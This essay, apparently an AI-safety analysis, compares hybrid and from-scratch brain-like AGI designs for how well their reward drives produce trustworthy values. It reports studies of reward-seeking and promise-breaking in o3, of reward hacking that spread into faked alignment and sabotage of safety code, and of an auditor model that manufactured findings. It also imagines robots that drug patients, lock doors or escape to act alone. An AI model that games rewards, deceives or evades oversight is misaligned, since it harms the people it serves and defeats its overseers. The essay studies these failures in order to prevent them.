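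Systems might also learn to game these rewards. Another commenter pointed out that a system could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, much as it could learn to fool an outside judge. Byrnes partly agreed. He noted that curiosity also rewards something internal, and he thinks curiosity makes alignment harder. The robot could also learn to avoid thinking about the man in the kitchen, as people avoid news about a famine.

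For these reasons Byrnes wants a research field devoted to designing reward functions. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Neuroscience has a similar imbalance. One suggested first project is to build a toy problem in which an agent can see information it isn't supposed to use, like a coding program that can see the tests for its code. Researchers could then try many reward functions and see which lead to misbehaviour quickly, slowly or not at all.

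Such a field would be very useful to auditors, because reading a rule helps them only if they can predict what it will produce. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a drive as complicated as compassion. Building a module with many adjustable settings and searching for the best combination would not be enough either. Byrnes warns that a 100-dimensional space of reward functions is useless if every point in it leads to a dangerous system.

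### Faithful drives would be hard to read

A module short enough to check in a day would leave out most human drives. Chen and Macosko describe many specialised cell types in the steering regions, and each may need its own explanation. A faithful copy of these circuits would be a very long program full of special cases, and simplifying it enough to make it clear would lose much of the resemblance to people.

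Even a long written module would be easier to check than drives scattered through a network's weights, and programmers already maintain systems with millions of lines of code. Interactions between the drives would be a worse problem than length. The number of pairs grows from 45 with ten drives to 499,500 with 1,000, and some pairs combine in ways that nobody would guess from the separate drives, as hunger and aggression do in mice.

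The strength of each drive matters too. Byrnes observes that people differ in how strong their drives are, and that those at either extreme often have serious psychological trouble. He wouldn't know how to find the right settings without experiments. An inspector who reads that compassion has a strength of 0.7 still doesn't know whether 0.7 is safe. Experiments may mislead, because laboratory conditions differ from those outside. Byrnes imagines an AI that turns out to feel compassion for other AIs but none for people.

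The best reply to these worries is that a modular system allows controlled experiments. Engineers could remove one drive, run the system through the same 1,000 scenes and record what changed. The result would depend on when they removed the drive. If they switched off compassion in a trained robot, it would probably keep helping people for some time, because its value function had already learned to rate helping highly, and a hasty tester might conclude that the drive was unnecessary. Training a second robot without the drive from the beginning would show what the drive had contributed to the first robot's values, but the engineers would have to pay for the whole training again.

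Keller and colleagues made the second kind of comparison by training separate versions of their virtual zebrafish with different drives. This was feasible because the fish's network was small and they were studying only one behaviour. For a human-level system, a company might be able to afford only a few such runs, far too few to test every drive, let alone every pair of drives.

### Evidence from language models

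Language models can provide some evidence about whether a known scoring rule produces a known goal. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work.

A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the two conflicted. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding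 task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise, and measured how often each copy broke it.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when it supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
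| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. As training went on, the model also became more likely to side with the grader against users or developers on harmless matters of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. The method seems sound, at least for simple preferences. When the team tried it on three models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

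The effect did not appear when vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested.

Other researchers are trying to explain how training spreads such tendencies. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a framework that measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, for a similar purpose. In a simple form it is:

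Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is how strongly an attempt at a task shows some trait, and w is how much training reinforces that attempt, scaled so that the average is 1. The first term on the right is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if attempts that show the trait more strongly tend to get more reinforcement. The second term covers changes in the trait as it passes from one round to the next.

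Suppose the care robot is cheerful on half of its visits. Cheerful visits happen to go a little better, so w is 1.2 for them and 0.8 for the rest. The covariance is 0.1, and if the second term is zero, the share of cheerful visits rises from 50% to 60% in one round. This can happen even if the drive module includes nothing about cheerfulness, and a harmful habit could spread in the same way.

To test the equation inside a network, researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. They tracked several internal features that the reward ignored, and kept the layers that produced these features unchanged, which removed the equation's second term. Over 20 training steps, the equation's predictions closely matched how the features changed.

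A readable reward rule could be much more informative if people could use it to forecast the effects of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts the effects of reinforcement learning by combining how common a behaviour was beforehand with how much the reward favoured it. These predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 training runs, and Beam's developers used them to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting. Formatting is easy to see and count, but a plan to deceive people might be so rare before training that nobody would measure it.

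Good traits can spread too. When researchers at OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a larger programme, the model became more truthful and more open to correction, including on kinds of task that the beneficial-trait training did not cover. But the toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what earns reward helps in every environment. If this also holds for real systems, varied training, the standard remedy for goal misgeneralisation, could encourage a different wrong goal. A brain-like AGI that learned throughout its life would have extremely varied training.

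The percentages for o3 are weak evidence of how often a brain-like AGI would break promises. A language model is first trained on a vast amount of human text, including text about AI training, and is graded by a program outside it. A drive module would be more like the human capacity for pleasure, and most people know roughly what gives them pleasure without making it their only aim. Byrnes instead expects the difference to make a brain-like AGI behave worse, because he thinks much of language models' good behaviour comes from imitating people. The more general result, that developers can know exactly how they score a system and still not know what it has learned to pursue, probably does apply to both designs.

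Højmark and colleagues' method, which tests a learned goal without requiring anyone to read the weights, may also work on brain-like systems. Engineers could give two copies of a robot opposite false beliefs about what its drive module rewards, then see whether the copies treat patients differently. They would first need a reliable way to implant such beliefs.

### Is a cortex trained on recordings easier to read?

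The hybrid might still be easier to audit overall if its learned part were unusually easy to interpret. It might be, because a recording-trained model predicts activity at known places in the brain, so its outputs come with anatomical labels. Neuroscientists already know something about what many of these places do. Researchers can also ask the people in the scanner what they saw, felt or remembered, and look for matching patterns in the model. None of this is possible with a network that has no human counterpart.

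But the labels apply to the model's outputs, and the reasons for its decisions would be in earlier layers, which may not work like a cortex. Bertram and colleagues' tests of the mouse model are a start, but they concern vision, not motives. The ordinary AI models inside TRIBE v2 would be as hard to inspect as any other network. If the hybrid kept learning after deployment, its internal patterns could gradually stop matching the labels.

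Real brains are not easy to read, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes language models as easier to inspect than emulations. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes treats whether a brain-like AGI would be easier to understand than a language model as a distraction, because his doubts about interpretability would remain either way. The same doubts apply when comparing the two brain-like designs, unless one were far easier to interpret than the other.

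Developers might use AI auditors for this work, since they already help to examine language models before release. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training a small model to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. When rewarded for alarming findings, the model learned to manufacture them, which is the same kind of failure as drowning out a man's groans with a radio instead of relieving his pain. A simple reward for identifying the hidden behaviour also failed, because the model learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

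Having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and including models with no hidden behaviours, worked better. The small auditor then scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for a much larger model, and hardly ever raised false alarms. This is progress, but most of the hidden behaviours came from written instructions the researchers had given the models. Rosu and Wang also cite earlier work in which auditing systems mostly failed against models trained to resist them.

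A from-scratch design would also offer the readable reward rule, the logs, the version history and the switches for separate drives. These features are a good reason to prefer either design to a system with no separate reward code, but not to prefer the hybrid to the from-scratch design. The hybrid's only advantage over it would be that inspectors could examine the cortex before anyone connected the drives. They could measure how common each behaviour was at that point and, with methods like Beam's, try to forecast which behaviours the drives would strengthen. A from-scratch network with its drives on from the start would have no comparable baseline, because its first actions would be close to random.

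In a from-scratch design, engineers choose the learning algorithm, the reward function and the training data, so they can at least list everything that shaped the system's motives. A hybrid might also pick up tendencies from the people whose brains were recorded, which nobody wrote into the drive module. If it treated foreigners coldly, the cause might be a badly set drive, something it had learned since, or the habits of a few dozen volunteers. An outside inspector would have to check the recordings as well as the code, but the volunteers might have good reasons to keep them private.

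## Would inherited human traits survive further learning?

Inspecting a hybrid's cortex before its drives are connected would show only how the system starts out. For value inheritance to work, human values would also have to last as the system kept learning. If the cortex stores an adult's values, recordings capture them and the model acts on them, the hybrid would begin work with roughly the motives of an ordinary adult.

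A care robot built on a hybrid model would still have to learn things on the job, such as the layout of a new ward, the patients' names and which of them dislike being touched. The same learning could also change the robot's goals. It would differ from human learning because the robot's drives would come from an engineer's module and its learning rules would probably not come from the brain recordings.

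Some change in a hybrid's values would be normal, since people's values change too. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes argues that every generation leaves the world to successors whose decisions it can't foresee, and nobody asks for proof that their values will stay fixed. He would accept an AI with a good disposition on similar terms. The essay's author replies that we can expect future humans to share our values because they are human, and that giving a new kind of mind values we like is a different problem. A hybrid falls somewhere between a future human and a new kind of mind, so whether we could expect it to keep sharing our values depends largely on whether it would change in the ways that people do.

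### Human for thirty seconds

The essay's warning about filling gaps with machine learning gives a reason to doubt that inherited human traits would survive further learning. Usefulness is much easier to score than goodness or human-likeness, and training for usefulness does not particularly tend to find the human way of doing a job.

The essay describes a hypothetical emulation whose builders have replaced human learning with a trained substitute. For about 30 seconds it behaves just like a person, because it relies mostly on what the builders copied. Over longer periods its behaviour depends more and more on what the substitute has learned, and its intelligence becomes more alien. Patches like this add ability but little or no humanity, and a hybrid would need more of them than an emulation.

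Even a small difference in a learning rule can change what a system wants. Imagine a gamble that wins 10 points half the time and loses 10 points the other half. A learner keeps an estimate, V, of what the gamble is worth, and adjusts it after each result in proportion to the error. If the learner adjusts equally for good and bad surprises, V settles around 0 and the gamble has no appeal. If good surprises count twice as much as bad ones, V settles where the two kinds of adjustment balance:

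2 × (10 − V) = 10 + V

This gives V ≈ 3.3, so the second learner will keep gambling. Both learners could start with the same values, have the same reward function and see the same results.

A defender of the hybrid could answer that builders can train the substitute to be human-like as well as useful. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a discussion of a plan to upload human minds, considers training a large network to imitate neural activity. One participant thought this would be slightly better than imitating people's words because recordings reveal more about the processes behind behaviour. The same participant still saw a serious risk that the network would go wrong in unfamiliar situations. Another was more hopeful, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that the simplest way to fake many things is to be the real thing.

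That hope is reasonable for abilities that the recordings show in many different forms. It is less reasonable for learning, because a few hours of recordings of someone watching films contain few examples of a person changing their mind or forming a habit.

### The missing learning rules

Builders would need a substitute because they don't know the brain's own learning rules. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. They know much less about how synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, or how the brain forms and removes them over days and weeks. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, researchers would need to follow individual synapses in an intact brain for hours or days, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue and can take only one picture.

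Some learning rules are also strange. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes describes how animals learn to avoid a food if nausea follows the meal by a few hours, but not if it follows within minutes or after several days. A proposed explanation involves two chemical processes in neurons of the insular cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that neurons respond only to events in the last few seconds would find the data baffling. Byrnes adds that some receptors can change a neuron's learning rule.

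Theorists have proposed many rules for synaptic plasticity, but *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) reports that existing models have found it extremely difficult to meet all the reasonable requirements at once. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) notes that synapses certainly change, but that it is less certain how those changes relate to learning. Researchers can find candidate rules by adjusting a rule until it solves a learning or memory task. This is a sensible way to generate hypotheses for neuroscience, but a team that put the resulting rule straight into a hybrid would be filling a gap with a rule trained to be useful.

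Most large simulations have avoided the problem by keeping connections fixed. *Event-based update of synapses in voltage-based learning rules* (2020) described large cortical network models as still restricted to fixed connections and offered software to help change this. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026) explains that adding or removing connections during a simulation is still difficult and slow, though newer software for graphics processors makes it easier. Better software will let engineers run a learning rule faster, but they still won't know from that whether the brain uses the same rule.

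Researchers could look for the brain's real learning rules by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring their chemical state at set times. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough. But researchers might only have to do most of this work once, because people probably differ much more in their wiring than in their learning rules.

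The same post suggests that the rules would have to be quite accurate. Antidepressants, sedatives, lack of sleep and small genetic differences can all affect memory, emotion or ways of thinking, yet some people can still think and speak after losing a lot of brain tissue. An emulation with slightly wrong rules would therefore probably speak coherently, but over time it might come to resemble someone who had taken a drug for years and was recognisably the same person with a different personality.

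### What a drug can do to an adult's conduct

Dopamine agonists are drugs that stimulate some of the brain's dopamine receptors. Doctors prescribe them for Parkinson's disease and for prolactinomas, which are usually benign tumours of the pituitary gland. Some patients develop impulse-control disorders, in which they can't resist gambling, shopping, eating or sex even when it harms them or others. These patients still have an adult's memories and moral education, so they provide a rough test of whether a mature cortex keeps behaviour steady when the signals behind motivation change.

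Most of the evidence comes from people with Parkinson's. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found signs of impulse control disorders in 15.4% of 253 patients who took dopamine agonists and 6.9% of 217 who did not. The share rose among users in a group followed for two years. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, which covers 613 patients in Spain, reports that the risk depends on the dose. But Parkinson's itself damages the dopamine system, so the drugs were not the only change to these patients' brains.

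People with pituitary tumours make a better comparison. Hamblin, White and colleagues (2025), in *Impulse control disorders in patients with pituitary adenoma*, studied patients at one British hospital. They compared 72 people with prolactinomas, who all took a dopamine agonist, with 71 people who had a different kind of pituitary tumour and took none. They left out anyone with a known history of impulse-control disorders, and used both a structured interview and a questionnaire:

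| Patients who screened positive | On a dopamine agonist | Not on one |
|---|---|---|
| Any disorder (interview) | 12.7% | 1.4% |
| Any disorder or related behaviour (questionnaire) | 46.5% | 18.6% |
| Compulsive buying (questionnaire) | 15.5% | 1.4% |
| Compulsive eating (questionnaire) | 26.1% | 10.3% |

The study looked at each patient only once, and the untreated patients were typically ten years older and most had had surgery. After allowing for age, the drug was still associated with about three times the odds of a positive questionnaire. However, higher doses were not associated with more disorders, and the differences in gambling and hypersexuality could have been due to chance. In a third group, of people with the hormonal disorder acromegaly, 12 patients on the drugs did not differ clearly from 45 who weren't taking them.

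A larger study in Brazil had mixed results. Daniel, Glezer and colleagues (2026), in *Increased impulsivity and higher odds of compulsive shopping among cabergoline-treated patients*, compared 131 people taking the dopamine agonist cabergoline for prolactinomas with 131 healthy people. The patients had a median impulsiveness score of 61, against 56 for the healthy group, on a scale from 30 to 120. But the same share of each group, 13.7%, screened positive for compulsive shopping. The patients had higher odds of compulsive shopping only after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, and the size of the difference depended on education.

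None of these studies assigned the drug at random, so they cannot prove that it caused the behaviour, but together they make it fairly likely that changing dopamine signals can alter the behaviour of some adults with settled values. One possible explanation resembles the gambling example. Dopamine neurons normally fire less after a disappointing result, and a drug that kept stimulating the receptors might partly mask that drop. But the drugs also act on circuits involved in self-control, so the problem may not be in learning at all.

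The results offer some support for value inheritance, because most patients in the British study screened negative in the interview even though many had taken the drug for years. But a dopamine agonist changes one chemical system to a limited degree and leaves the patient's other drives working, whereas a hybrid would have an engineer's version of every drive. Patients can also tell a doctor that something is wrong and stop taking the drug, but a robot that had begun to enjoy the wrong things might see no reason to report a problem.

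### A penalty for moving away from people

Developers of language models often use a penalty like the last term in Donoso's formula. For a hybrid, the starting point would be a human-derived policy, π₀, which gives the probability of each action before the system learned from its new drives. The developers would then look for the policy π with the highest average value of:

r(a) − β log [π(a) / π₀(a)]

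Here r(a) is the reward for action a, and β again sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy turns out to be:

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the system starts with the human probability of each act and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. A larger β makes the factor less sensitive to reward.

Suppose a care robot has a badly set drive for company. The human-derived policy assigns a 0.1% probability to locking a door so that a visitor can't leave, but this act earns the robot 10 points more than the alternatives, which all earn the same.

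| β | Factor for the extra reward | Probability of locking the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 | 96% |
| 2 | 148 | 13% |
| 5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |

With β = 1, the robot almost always locks the door, which the human-derived policy would do once in a thousand times. With β = 5, it rarely locks the door, but over 100 such choices it has about a 52% chance of doing so at least once, compared with about 10% under the human-derived policy.

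The penalty discourages good acts as strongly as bad ones. If the 0.1% act were an unusual way to calm a frightened patient, and it really was 10 points better than the alternatives, a robot with β = 5 would still hardly ever try it. Engineers would have to either accept a less capable robot or lower β and trust the reward more.

They might also want to update π₀ as the robot learned, because otherwise the penalty would discourage even ordinary adjustments to a new job. But updating it can undo the protection. Suppose the engineers set β to 5, train the robot to its best policy, make this policy the new π₀ and repeat. The factor of 7.4 applies each round, so after five rounds the combined factor is exp(10), and the robot locks the door 96% of the time, exactly as if β had been 1.

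A more basic difficulty is that today's recording-trained models predict brain activity rather than choose actions, so builders would have to create π₀ partly from other data, such as records of human behaviour. π₀ would also be unreliable in situations unlike those in the data. If it mistakenly gave a terrible act a probability of 30%, the penalty would help preserve the mistake.

Still, the hybrid has the advantage of a human starting point to stay close to. An untrained network has no useful π₀, but a from-scratch team could get one without brain recordings by training a separate model to imitate people.

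### Narrow training with broad effects

The penalty directly restrains a system only in the situations where its developers calculate it. If they train a robot on kitchen work, the penalty may keep its behaviour in kitchens close to human behaviour while its behaviour elsewhere changes. Experiments on language models suggest that such changes can be large.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user had asked for insecure code for a class. The model had apparently learned something about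 the assistant's intentions as well as how to write insecure code.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to pretend to share its developers' goals and cooperate with people who had harmful aims. In one test it tried to sabotage safety research code about 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the other misbehavior, although the model still cheated.

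Like a hybrid, these models learned to imitate people before they learned from rewards. If a hybrid's drive module rewarded one petty form of dishonesty, the hybrid might start to misbehave in more serious ways. But language models have read about many honest and dishonest characters, and a little training may only change which kind they imitate. Human traits might be harder to switch in a network trained on brain activity. Broad effects can also be good, as OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits showed. The experiments are a reason to test a hybrid far outside the tasks it trained on, but its builders can't use them to predict how much it would change.

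### Learning less, or not acting at all

Builders could avoid much of this drift by freezing the cortex, which would preserve its concepts and habits. But this would protect the system's values only if they also froze everything else that affects its choices. In Byrnes's model, thought assessors link concepts to drives. If the assessors kept learning, a robot could come to value patients differently even though its concept of a patient hadn't changed.

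The system would lose a lot of ability if all of it were frozen. The discussion of the uploading plan compares such a system to H.M., a patient who could not form new lasting memories after brain surgery. A commenter there suspected that the system could do tasks it already knew well but not ones that required it to think. In the comments on the gap-filling essay, Byrnes similarly says that a snapshot of a cortex might reveal what someone knows but not how they work out something new. He adds that language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge.

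These objections may be too strong, since language models also run with fixed weights and can partly make up for it by keeping written notes. A frozen hybrid could do the same, but notes would be a poor replacement for a skill that takes months of practice. The notes could also change its behaviour, much as a persuasive book can change a person's.

Another possibility is to let the system learn for a short time and then reset it. A commenter on the essay expected models trained on brain recordings to behave like people for a limited number of seconds, and suggested that many short-lived copies could work together. Short episodes would be easier to check against real people. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, ordinary neural networks could probably learn to copy an emulation's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost, but it is much less certain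 that they could copy how someone's beliefs develop over months or years.

The difficulty is passing work from one episode to the next. An eight-hour job would take 960 copies working for 30 seconds each. Even if each copy had a one in a thousand chance of introducing a serious misunderstanding, only 38% of such jobs would finish without one. Longer episodes would need fewer handovers but allow more drift. The essay asks what such a system could do that existing AI couldn't, and nobody has shown that it could do anything.

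The hybrid might instead be frozen and used as an evaluator, judging how people would feel about plans proposed by another AI. The evaluator would need no drive to act and no long-term learning, so it would avoid many of the problems above. But the other AI would do all the planning, and could find plans that the evaluator rated too highly. The evaluator would also struggle with any plan that a person would have to study for a week to understand.

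*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that even a full emulation would be very useful as a reference for human values. Language models have already learned a great deal about those values from text, researchers can interview living people, and one person's brain might not represent everyone else's values. A frozen evaluator built from many people's recordings could still be useful if it answered faster than a human panel and predicted the panel's considered judgements better than a language model did. Researchers could test this long before anyone built a complete hybrid by giving a panel new moral dilemmas and comparing both systems' predictions with the panel's answers.

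## How trustworthy would a from-scratch design be?

A from-scratch design would inherit no human values, good or bad. Its motives would come entirely from its reward function and its experience, so its builders would have to get both right.

If developers choose a reward just because it produces impressive results, Byrnes expects the system to resemble a callous sociopath. It would understand people well, and would lie to them or hurt them whenever that served its goals. He points out that people with very weak social drives can still run companies and do science, so a machine could presumably be very intelligent without caring about anyone. Rewards for useful work are also much easier to write than rewards for kindness. For example, a company could reward an AI for increasing a bank balance. The AI might do what its owners wanted for years, then start hacking banks once it was able to.

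Learning alone would not make the system kind either. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program. If its programmers set every reward to zero, it would act at random forever and never begin to pursue justice.

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally from the way brains learn to predict rewards. On this view, a system that has learned to dislike its own pain may also dislike the thought of someone else's, because the two thoughts are similar. *Against empathy-by-default* replies that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Millidge could be right about a system early in its learning, but one that kept learning would probably discover that other people's pain doesn't hurt it.

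Motives can also be strange without being dangerous. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that a less human-like system would be harder to predict in new situations, but distinguishes this from the system being unsafe. Still, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* argues that nobody should build AGI from reinforcement learning and search without a much better plan for making it friendly.

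### Choosing its goals or giving it human drives

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes two ways to avoid building a sociopathic AGI. In "controlled AGI", the designers decide what the system should want, such as to design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and use the reward function and other tools to make it want that. In "social-instinct AGI", they give the system drives modelled on the ones behind human compassion and morality. They would not know exactly which goals it would develop, but would trust the process that produced them.

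Byrnes is more optimistic about social-instinct AGI than about controlled AGI, because human drives at least sometimes produce good people, while nobody has seen a controlled AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he doesn't know how to make a brain-like AGI pursue something as complicated as what people would want if they knew more. He thinks engineers could probably install simpler goals, especially ones about people's feelings, but these are risky in a very capable system. If the goal is for people to be pleased with its answers today, a persuasive wrong answer works as well as a correct one, and if the goal is for them to be pleased in the long run, the system has a reason to brainwash them.

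Engineers could combine the two approaches. For example, they might give the solar-cell designer some compassion to restrain it in situations they hadn't foreseen.

Builders who copied human drives still could not assume that the system would behave like a person. Human behaviour would be a reliable guide only if the system resembled people in every respect, and it almost certainly would not. It would probably develop without a human body or community, and could have ten times as many neurons as a person. Its drives would also be an incomplete copy. Byrnes hopes that 20% of the brain's social circuitry might account for 80% of human social behaviour.

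The builders would therefore need a theory of how drives and experience together form a moral character, which Byrnes compares to a textbook that nobody has written. A hybrid's builders would need much of the same theory for their drive module, though a human-derived cortex might make human behaviour a somewhat better guide.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes's proposal centres on two rewards. Sympathy Reward, described in *Social drives 1*, makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering, which should make a system want to help people. Approval Reward, described in *Social drives 2*, applies when another person is thinking about you. It makes you feel good if someone you like or admire is pleased with you and bad if they are disappointed, which should make a system helpful and inclined to follow social norms.

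Because both rewards respond to thoughts, people can get a little approval just by imagining how they look to someone they admire. Byrnes guesses that many people do this thousands of times a day. Over the years this shapes their self-image, so someone who is proud of being honest may stay honest when nobody is watching. An ordinary reward would not have this effect. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* that if engineers secretly pressed a reward button whenever they noticed a robot following a rule, the robot would learn to want people to notice it following rules.

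Sympathy can fail in several ways. A robot that feels bad about a patient's pain could relieve the pain, but it could also stop paying attention to the patient, come to see him as an enemy or persuade itself that he is fine. It might sympathise with the wrong things, such as teddy bears, and spend money on their welfare. People could also manipulate it by pretending to suffer.

A more serious problem is that sympathy favours pleasure even when people want something else. A superintelligent system with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually prevents such behaviour in people by making us care whether others accept what we do to them.

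But a desire for approval can also encourage flattery, hiding mistakes and taking credit for other people's work. The norms the system followed would depend on whom it admired. Powerful people often surround themselves with flatterers, and a superintelligent system that craved admiration might alter people's brains to get more of it.

It is also unclear whether a desire for approval would restrain a system much more powerful than the people around it. Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A system that knew it would never get caught might not feel this. But he also readily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he is right, which suggests that he cares about being honest and correct as well as being liked. He concludes that pride in being honest and correct can survive a huge imbalance of power if the system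 develops it in the right way, though introspection by one unusually scrupulous person is weak evidence for this.

The two rewards also have to be in balance. Suppose a care robot values each unit of pleasure it gives someone at s points, and loses points for effort or for anything it would be ashamed of. With some invented numbers, its choices might look like this:

| Possible act | Pleasure | Points lost | The robot does it if |
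|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a blanket for a patient who is cold | 3 | 1 | s is above 0.33 |
| Sedate a patient who has refused a sedative | 6 | 4 | s is above 0.67 |
| Keep a patient in permanent drugged bliss against her will | 60 | 4 | s is above 0.07 |

If only the first two acts were possible, any s between 0.33 and 0.67 would give good behaviour. No value works once the third becomes possible, since a robot that cared enough to fetch the blanket would also drug the patient. The robot might do this if it had learned shame from everyday cases and felt no worse about permanent sedation than about a single dose. If its shame about permanent sedation grew to 40 points, the threshold for the third act would rise to 0.67. Byrnes argues that there should be a workable strength of sympathy, enough to matter but not enough to override everything else, but he doesn't know what it is. New technology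 could keep changing which strengths work by making new acts possible.

### A machine that hates being confused

Engineers would also have to influence which virtues the system was proud of. Byrnes describes two ways people acquire such pride, using the example of a man who becomes a wine connoisseur. The man's friends may admire people who know about wine, or he may love wine himself, come to admire others who love it, and feel proud to be like them.

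Byrnes prefers to build an AGI's honesty on something the AGI enjoys. If the system learned honesty by seeking a particular person's approval, it might learn to seem honest instead, because seeming honest gets an immediate reaction. But a system that hated being confused and loved understanding things might come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth, as he thinks he did. He would ask such a system to study the dangers of superintelligent AI and tell people what their options are.

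This is his favourite plan, but he expects it to fail. People might ignore the system's advice, or it might care so much about the outcome that it escapes to act on its own. His Approval Reward proposal is the most developed one for giving a from-scratch system human-like drives, but in the comments on *6 reasons* he says he has strong concerns that it won't work on AGI, though he has no proof that it can't.

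### What its builders would control

The from-scratch design has practical advantages over the hybrid. Its builders would know the architecture, could keep a complete record of the training, and could choose every experience in the system's childhood. They would not need brain recordings, so they could train larger systems without waiting for better scanners.

If a system turned out cruel, developers could also change one drive or one part of its upbringing, repeat the training and compare the results. How often they could do this is uncertain. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need far less computing power than most people imagine. He estimates a system might run 1,000 times faster than a brain, so 20 years of experience would take about a week. A team could then try around 50 upbringings a year on one set of machines. But if training takes so little computing power and time, careless groups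 could do it too, and governments would find it very hard to keep track of them.

The builders of a from-scratch design might be able to leave out some of the worst human motives. In Byrnes's model, the circuit behind sympathy and approval also makes people enjoy their enemies' suffering and want to pick fights. He thinks engineers could turn these effects down or off. A hybrid's engineers could also leave them out of the drive module, but the hybrid's cortex might still contain habits of resentment from the people whose brains they recorded.

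Byrnes thinks people understand each other's feelings partly by briefly simulating them, so a system designed without spite might fail to understand spiteful people. He suspects that engineers may have to include a small amount of spite, perhaps only during training. A from-scratch system would also be exposed to plenty of human malice if it learned from ordinary text and video, though it would not necessarily be motivated to copy it.

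### Does the cortex really start empty?

If the human cortex learns everything from scratch, a machine with human-like drives and a human-like upbringing could in principle develop human-like values without brain recordings. If the cortex has important content built in, an empty network would lack it, and recordings of adult brains might supply some of it.

One argument for an empty cortex is its uniformity. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the neocortex, which is most of the human cortex, as relatively simple and consistent in structure, although its parts do very different jobs. Experiments on animals suggest that a region's job depends heavily on its inputs. In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000), von Melchner, Pallas and Sur describe operating on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part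 of the brain that normally handles hearing. As adults, the ferrets responded as though they saw, rather than heard, lights that only the rewired pathway could detect.

Experience can also determine whether a specialised region develops at all. Monkeys normally have patches of cortex that respond especially to faces. *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) reports that monkeys raised by masked human carers, without ever seeing a face, did not develop these patches, although they did develop regions that responded to hands.

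Evidence of early specialisation points the other way. Kosakowski and colleagues (2022) scanned infants between two and nine months old and found regions of the cortex that already responded selectively to faces, bodies or places. Infants of that age have seen many faces, so the result shows only that specialisation comes quickly. A finding by Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) is harder to explain away. In people blind from birth, a region in about the usual place responded selectively to 3D-printed faces that they felt with their hands. That region could not have learned about faces from sight. Its inborn connections to other regions may make it suited to processing faces, an explanation that Byrnes's theory allows.

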